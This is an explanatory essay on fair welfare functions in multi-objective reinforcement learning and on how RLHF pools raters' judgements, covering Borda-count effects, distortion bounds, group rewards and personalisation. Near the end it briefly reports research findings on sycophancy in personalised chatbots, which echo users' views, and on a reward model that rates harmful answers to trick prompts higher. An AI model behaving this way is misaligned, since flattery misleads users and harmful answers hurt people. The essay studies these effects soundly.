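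Lorenz dominance can fail to eliminate very unequal options. Michailidis and colleagues point out that (8, 0) and (3, 4) both remain, because neither of their Lorenz vectors, (0, 8) and (3, 7), dominates the other. They also let decision-makers loosen the test by choosing a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The test then compares $\lambda$ times each option's sorted utilities plus $1-\lambda$ times its Lorenz vector. For example, (5, 4) eliminates (8, 0) if $\lambda$ is at most 0.25, but not if it is higher.

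### Generalised Gini functions

To choose between A and B, the town has to say how much more the worst-off person counts. A generalised Gini welfare function does this with weights that fall from the worst-off person to the best-off:

$$G_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Each weight belongs to a position in the ranking, not to a particular person, so Tess gets the largest weight under A but would get the smallest under C. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this family includes several familiar rules as limiting cases. The function approaches the average as the weights become equal, and the minimum as all the weight shifts to the worst-off person. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the function ranks policies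 by their lowest utility, breaking ties by the second-lowest, then the third-lowest.

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.4 | 4 | 1.8 |

A is worth $9 - 8w_1$ and B is always worth 4, so the choice switches when the worst-off person's weight reaches 0.625. C can't win with any weights of this kind. We can see why by writing the function in terms of the Lorenz vector, with $w_{n+1} = 0$:

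$$G_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\,L_k(\mathbf{u}).$$

Every difference in weights is positive, so a policy with a dominating Lorenz vector always scores higher.

Someone still has to set the weights. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one network to produce fair policies for many different weights, so that users can choose the weights after training. This is useful when the users have authority over the decision, but it doesn't settle who should have that authority. If the three residents choose the weights after seeing the table, Rosa and Sam will want $w_1$ below 0.625 and Tess will want it above. Their choice of weights would amount to a vote between A and B, which A would win by two votes to one.

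A council could avoid this by fixing the weights before it knows who will be worst off and then using them for many decisions. Its members would also need to understand the weights, which are easier to judge as exchange rates than as a list of decimals. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, one point for the worst-off person is worth as much as six for the best-off. Engineers can report that the choice switches at 0.625, but they have no special claim to decide which side of that value the town should be on.

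Siddique, Li and Cao also argue that the convex coverage set always contains a fairest policy. This is false if the town must run one fixed policy, because B is the fairest policy in the second row of the table but doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the residents' utilities. The argument works if the town can choose a policy at random. A fairest policy is then some mixture of policies in the set, such as a coin flip between A and C.

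### Fair chances and fair results

The coin flip gives every resident an expected utility of 5, while B gives each of them 4. But the flip always leaves someone with a utility of 1, either Tess if the town gets A or Rosa and Sam if it gets C.

| With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | Coin flip | B |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of the expected utilities | 5 | 4 |
| Expected welfare of the results | 2.6 | 4 |

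Economists call the first approach ex ante and the second ex post. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between SER and ESR, with a welfare function in place of one person's utility. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the welfare of the results because they didn't want to call a policy fair if it was unfair every time it ran. As with SER, averaging before applying the welfare function makes sense if the town tosses the coin every morning, but not if it tosses once to decide where to build a road.

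### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids this conflict because it gives the same answer whether the planner averages over possible outcomes before or after adding up the stakeholders' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this was a defect. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a benefit that only one of them can have. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) sets out the problem with three lotteries, the last of which instead gives the benefit to both of them or to neither.

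| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wins for certain | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| One winner, chosen by coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Both win or neither does | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

The expected total is 1 in every row, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks all three equally. Diamond thought it was better to toss a coin for the prize than to hand it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a chance. Harsanyi's premises rule this out because, under independence, a coin flip between two equally good options is no better than either.

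Caring about inequality in the results doesn't distinguish Ann's certain win from the coin toss, because one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 in both of the first two rows. A rule that looks only at people's chances prefers the coin toss, but it can't distinguish the toss from the lottery in which both win or neither does. Many people would prefer that lottery because both people always get the same result.

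Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed scoring the chances and the results separately, then taking a weighted average of the two scores. If we use the minimum for both scores and weight them equally, the three lotteries get 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which is the intuitive order. In the town, B then scores 4 and the coin flip scores 3. The coin flip scores higher only if the residents' chances have more than three-quarters of the weight.

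The intuition about the last lottery is weaker than it seems. Fleurbaey describes Ralph Keeney's observation that many people would rather accept one certain death than a 50 per cent risk of two deaths. If 1 means that a person lives and 0 that they die, these people would rank the last lottery below the first.

A well-known objection to Diamond is that his view would require tossing coins forever. Once Ann has won, the planner again faces a choice between giving her the prize and tossing a coin, and on Diamond's view the coin is fairer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that the planner should take the past into account. Bob has had his chance, so his claim is no longer equal to Ann's. They replace Harsanyi's independence condition with weaker ones that favour randomising between equally good options, and show that welfare must then be a quadratic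 function of people's expected utilities, such as the product of two people's expected utilities.

In one example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 points, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 points to a person and both units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each expects 7 points and the product is 49. Suppose person 1 wins. If the planner then ignores the coin toss, keeping the even split of money gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to person 2 gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner abandons the plan. But if the planner also counts what would have happened had person 2 won, giving person 2 all the money only when person 1 wins lowers the product to 6 × 7.5 = 45, so the planner keeps the plan. This is consistent, but it leaves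 the loser with 2 points and the winner with 12 because the loser might have won.

In another reply, in 1975, Harsanyi argued that the accidents of birth already distribute people's advantages at random, and he saw no reason why an official's lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal respond that if the accidents of birth were already a lottery, their theory may not require a second one. But the theory doesn't specify when to start counting chances, so it doesn't settle whether Bob has already had his chance.

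The philosopher John Broome suggested counting unfair treatment as a harm to Bob. If Ann's certain win wrongs Bob, his utility under that policy is below 0, and a sum of utilities can favour the coin toss. This preserves Harsanyi's formula but makes it less informative. As Fleurbaey notes, independence conditions lose their force once the description of an outcome can include how it came about.

Fleurbaey replies by questioning the value of the coin toss. A tossed coin obeys the laws of physics, so the winner is already determined when it leaves the hand, as if the name were written on the coin in letters that nobody can read. An evaluator who could read the name would know who was going to win, and an impartial one wouldn't care which person it was. Tossing the coin is therefore no better than giving the prize to Ann, provided that whoever picked her was impartial. If she was picked because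 she was the niece of the king's butler, the objection is to the favouritism.

I find this persuasive about the coin itself, but we rarely know that a planner is impartial, and a lottery is an easy way to prevent favouritism. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to guard against partiality.

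By the same reasoning, an evaluator who knew how the coin would land might well prefer B for the town, because B leaves everyone with 4 points, while the coin flip leaves someone with 1 whichever way it lands. But all three residents prefer the coin flip, so choosing B means giving up Harsanyi's premise that the group should follow unanimous preferences. Fleurbaey accepts this, arguing that such preferences rest on not knowing who will lose.

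### Policies that remember past rewards

Whether a fair policy needs memory also depends on whether the planner applies the welfare function to expected rewards or to the rewards actually received. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer proved that in the first case there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. In the second case, a policy that ignores the past can perform very badly.

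Fan and colleagues show this with $n$ people, one of whom receives a point at random. The agent must then give a point to everyone except one person. If it remembers who already has a point, it leaves that person out and everybody ends up with 1. If it sees only the current state, which is the same whoever got the first point, it leaves out the right person with probability $1/n$, and otherwise somebody ends up with nothing. Fan and colleagues measure welfare by the $n$th root of the product of the utilities, which is zero if anyone has zero. With ten people, the expected welfare is therefore 1 with memory and 0.1 without. Yet if the agent without memory picks at random, each person still expects exactly 1 point, so a planner who looks only at each person's expected points will not detect the problem.

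Generalised Gini functions need memory for the same reason. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has one last point to give to either of two users. The point should go to the second user if they have 10 and 2 points so far, and to the first if they have 2 and 10. As in ESR algorithms, adding the rewards so far to the state solves the problem.

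This makes the problem larger, and it can be hard to solve even when nothing is random. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the product-based welfare of the results includes, as a special case, dividing indivisible items among people. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best answer for every such problem. However, an efficient method can find the randomised policy that maximises the welfare of expected rewards.

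### What fairness costs in experiments

Fan and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated taxi that serves several routes, each of which counts as one user. Welfare was again the geometric mean of the users' rewards. An agent that maximised a weighted sum earned the highest total reward by concentrating on the easy routes, and no choice of weights made it serve them all. The agent that considered past rewards when choosing where to drive had the highest welfare and the second-highest total. It did better on both measures than an agent that had learned the same values but ignored past rewards.

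Siddique, Li and colleagues report more detailed figures for an agent that harvests four crops, which grow back at different speeds and represent four users. They used three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). Some agents learned to maximise total reward, and others learned to maximise a generalised Gini function. A third group learned to maximise total reward, and the researchers then steered them towards fairness during use. To do this, a second network estimated how each action would affect welfare, given the rewards so far, and shifted the agent's probabilities towards the better actions. The table shows the total reward, with the worst-off crop's share in brackets.

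| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Trained on Gini welfare | Trained on the total, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 483 (52) | 804 (0.03) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 614 (0.00) | 695 (0.02) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 619 (0.05) | 639 (0.22) |

With PPO, training with the Gini welfare function reduced total reward by 31 per cent and raised the worst-off crop's reward from almost nothing to 52. Total reward fell by about four points for each point the worst-off crop gained, although the gain varied widely over the five runs. With the other two algorithms, the same welfare function did not help the worst-off crop. Choosing a fair welfare function therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to act on it.

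Steering raised the total every time but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. The totals could rise only because the original agents hadn't found the best way to maximise them, so the increase doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without lowering the best possible total. Steering worked better in a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where the two users were the two species. The steered agents protected the smaller population best, with totals close to those of the ordinary agents. One likely reason for the difference is that steering multiplies the probabilities an agent already has, so it does little for a crop the agent almost never goes near.

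The otter study also mixes the two kinds of fairness. Siddique, Li and colleagues say they want to maximise the welfare of expected rewards, but the theorem behind their method concerns the expected welfare of the results. They calculated the welfare scores from rewards averaged over many runs. An agent that saved the otters in half of the runs and the abalone in the other half would score well on that measure.

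## One reward function learned from many people's judgements

Every rule for dividing benefits fairly requires information about how well off each person would be. The usual method of training language models on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't collect this information. Raters see a prompt with two possible responses and choose the better one. A program then fits a reward model to all the raters' choices, and this model gives any response a single score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. The reward model is a utility function over responses, but RLHF doesn't specify whose utility it represents.

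### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73 per cent, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88 per cent. The program sets the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

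This is a reasonable model of one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Applied to a pool of raters, it assumes that they all share the same rewards and differ only by chance. Suppose 70 per cent of choices favour one response. The program gives that response a reward about 0.85 higher than the other's, whether each rater would choose it 70 per cent of the time or 70 per cent of raters always prefer it and the rest never do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That works for judging whether a sum is correct, but not how blunt an answer should be.

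### Pooling as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward function learned from the pooled judgements of raters who disagree ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward function can assign any reward to each response.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank X above Y above Z, and 40 per cent rank Y above Z above X. With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, the average scores are

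- X: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- Y: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- Z: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Y wins, although 60 per cent of raters prefer X to it.

The reward model reaches the same order because of how it fits the data. At the best fit, the wins it predicts for each response add up to the wins that response actually had:

$$\sum_{y' \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y'),$$

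where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side is always larger for a response with a higher reward, so the two orders must agree. In the example the best fit gives X a reward of about 1.24, Y 1.55 and Z 0, and it misses all three comparisons.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
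| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

Further training can turn this small lead into a model that almost always gives Y. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the three responses start out equally likely, the model gives Y 51 per cent of the time when $\lambda$ is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 0.1.

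Y is a defensible choice, because everybody ranks it first or second while 40 per cent rank X last. As Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. The winner also changes easily for reasons unrelated to what people want from X and Y, which is harder to defend.

If the original model never produces Z, X beats Y by 60 to 40. If it produces Z and three paraphrases of Y that raters like exactly as much as Y, X also wins, with 60 per cent of its comparisons against 58 per cent for each version of Y. Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

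They also report that many prominent systems replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. This amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts the one-to-one contests each response wins. X wins both of its contests, so this step, which looks like data cleaning, changes the winner to X. Raters can also change the winner if just over a third of X's supporters falsely rank Y last.

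A real reward model also can't assign each response a reward independently of the others, because it scores them all with the same parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can even rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it.

### Strength of preference

Each rater's choice shows which response they prefer but not by how much. The 60 per cent and the 40 per cent of raters could have either of the following sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

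| | The 60% (X, Y, Z) | The 40% (X, Y, Z) | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority barely prefers X to Y | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Majority strongly prefers X to Y | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If people always choose the response they prefer, both populations give identical answers to every comparison. Pooled training picks Y for both, which is right for the first and badly wrong for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to determine which response has the highest average utility. Pooling does rank responses correctly by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every response.

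Their example of the harm is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

Pooling judgements can merge different objectives as well as different people's preferences. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model is trained without information about which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on both halves and tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent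 for a model trained only on harmlessness. The harmlessness model, however, was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of 50 per cent. They then trained a model that gives each response a range of possible utilities, and scored responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate of favouring harmful answers from 25 to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68 to 66 per cent.

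Asking each rater for more information would also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. Numerical ratings directly record how strong each person's preferences are, but averaging them requires comparing the strength of preferences between people.

### How far pooled training can fall short

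Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss as distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the trained policy achieves. They assume each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta$ measuring how reliably they pick what they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

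If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. To see why, suppose 2.5 per cent of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and the others at 0.01. The few choose their favourite almost every time and the many choose almost at random, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. Nothing in the data identifies the special response, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

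For pooled training without a penalty on moving away from the original model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of that factor, or about 6.4, so people would get at least 16 per cent of the best possible average. Real training has such a penalty, and with it the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit if the pairs shown to raters are chosen in certain ways.

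Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower bound exactly, with or without the penalty. It skips the reward model and looks for a response, or a random mix of responses, that no other mix would beat in comparisons on average. In the example it always gives X, which beats both alternatives. X is the worse choice if the majority barely prefers it, so the method with the best worst-case guarantee doesn't give the best result for every population. The bounds describe populations built to be difficult, and they don't measure how much average utility existing chatbots lose.

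### Who the raters are

However well judgements are combined, they come only from the people asked. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that the major companies employ teams of full-time raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many judgements come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the company. Opening the work to volunteers doesn't necessarily make the pool more representative. In one crowdsourced dataset, 89 per cent of raters identified as male and the median age was 26. Outsiders often can't check who the raters are. In Google's reports on its early Gemini models, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no figure for the amount of preference data and only general statements about the raters' diversity.

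Using the chatbot's own users as raters would make the two groups more alike, but users have no obligation to answer carefully. Companies could also recruit representative samples. Neither step would change how the program combines the answers, so Y would still win if a perfectly representative sample split 60 to 40 in its favour.

A representative sample of raters also needs varied responses to choose from, because people can't choose an answer that isn't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards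 secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When four answers were sampled from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time.

Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15 to 60 per cent. The team used this technique to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The team's measurements depend on another language model's judgement of which values a response expresses. That model was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on labelled examples, which is accurate enough to establish such a large gap but not its exact size.

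### Separate rewards for groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group of raters. Nobody has to label the raters by group. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then applies the minimum rule to groups, training the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

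In their larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with conflicting tastes. The table shows how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training data (majority to minority) | Reward accuracy: majority, minority | Win rate: majority, minority |
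|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1 to 1 | 67%, 70% | 56%, 52% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 73%, 49% | 58%, 44% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 72%, 42% | 55%, 45% |
| Separate rewards, worst-off group maximised | – | 58%, 60% |

When the majority had ten times as many raters as the minority, the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. The groups in the last row seem to have been of equal size, so its much better result should be compared with the first row. On two other pairs of groups, the gains over equal pooling were only 1 to 3 points, which is about one answer with 50 test prompts. The experiment is good evidence against pooling unequal groups, but it doesn't show that the program can find a small minority among real people, whose tastes are less clear-cut.

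A chatbot often has some information about its user and can answer different people differently. The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this by keeping a mix of responses for each group and giving each user a weighted blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. Groups may overlap, as with parents and people who work from home. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The number of comparisons needed barely rises with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group has 1 per cent of users, the method therefore needs about ten times as many comparisons as it would if that group had 10 per cent.

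They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving coffee at random gave 1.12, so learning a single policy for everyone left some group worse off than random choice did. In a second test, which used a language model's ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Both tests were small and used a fixed set of options, and the researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings. Nobody had yet shown the same gains in a full-sized chatbot, and in March 2026 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still described parts of this work as some way from settled practice.

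### Keeping the objectives separate

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues instead propose keeping separate rewards for values such as honesty, safety and brevity, preparing a coverage set of policies, and choosing among them later. A welfare function such as the generalised Gini would combine the stakeholders' utilities.

For a large language model, preparing many policies could be too expensive. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues developed a shortcut that trains one copy of the model for each objective and averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. Chatbot designers can therefore already offer adjustable trade-offs. But in 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that combined several objectives with several stakeholders' utilities. Most algorithms could handle only two to four objectives, while a standard list of basic human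 values has ten.

Separate objectives would have avoided the confusion between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data, because each judgement would have been identified as being about one or the other. But the judgements on each objective would still need to be pooled. Raters can disagree about what is harmful, and a single harmlessness score averages over their different judgements.

### One common model or many personal ones

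The town has to run one traffic policy, but a chatbot can give X to the people who want X and Y to the rest. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that personal models would help people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. She cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on a benchmark of personalised writing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests that making general models bigger won't be enough to match personal ones. In one family of reward models, the 20-billion-parameter version predicted personal preferences less well than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three subject areas.

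Few users will answer enough questions to train their own reward model, so researchers describe each user by a handful of numbers, such as weights on shared components of reward, and estimate them from a few choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) sensibly proposes testing this approach by checking whether a user's own reward predicts their choices better than one fitted to another user chosen at random.

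The claim that personal models leave nobody worse off holds only if the user is the only person affected. A landlord who wants help to get rid of a tenant quickly may be pleased with a personalised answer, but that answer also affects the tenant, who has no say in it.

Personalisation may also give people what they like rather than what serves them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies sycophancy, the tendency to echo a user's views, as the best-documented side effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised models were more emotionally supportive, but whether they also deferred to users' beliefs depended on the role they were playing. Pooled training doesn't avoid sycophancy, since raters like agreement too, but a personalised model has information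 about which opinions its user holds.

A shared model has practical advantages: every rater's answer improves it for everyone, outside researchers can test one system instead of millions, and people who argue about the news at least get the same account of it. People may also disagree less than advocates of personalisation suggest. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters how one should act in everyday situations and found similar average answers in every demographic group it recorded. But people within each group can still disagree when the averages are similar, and Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement within all five countries.

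Most proposals therefore combine the two. Gârbacea would let models adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. *Position* (2026) gives those limits priority and acknowledges that they would overrule many preferences that people actually have. Adapting to each user works well for tone, length and technical detail, where an answer that suits one user doesn't harm anyone else. But the combined approach leaves the hardest disagreements, such as what counts as harmful, to the part of the model that all users share, which still needs some rule for combining raters' judgements on them.
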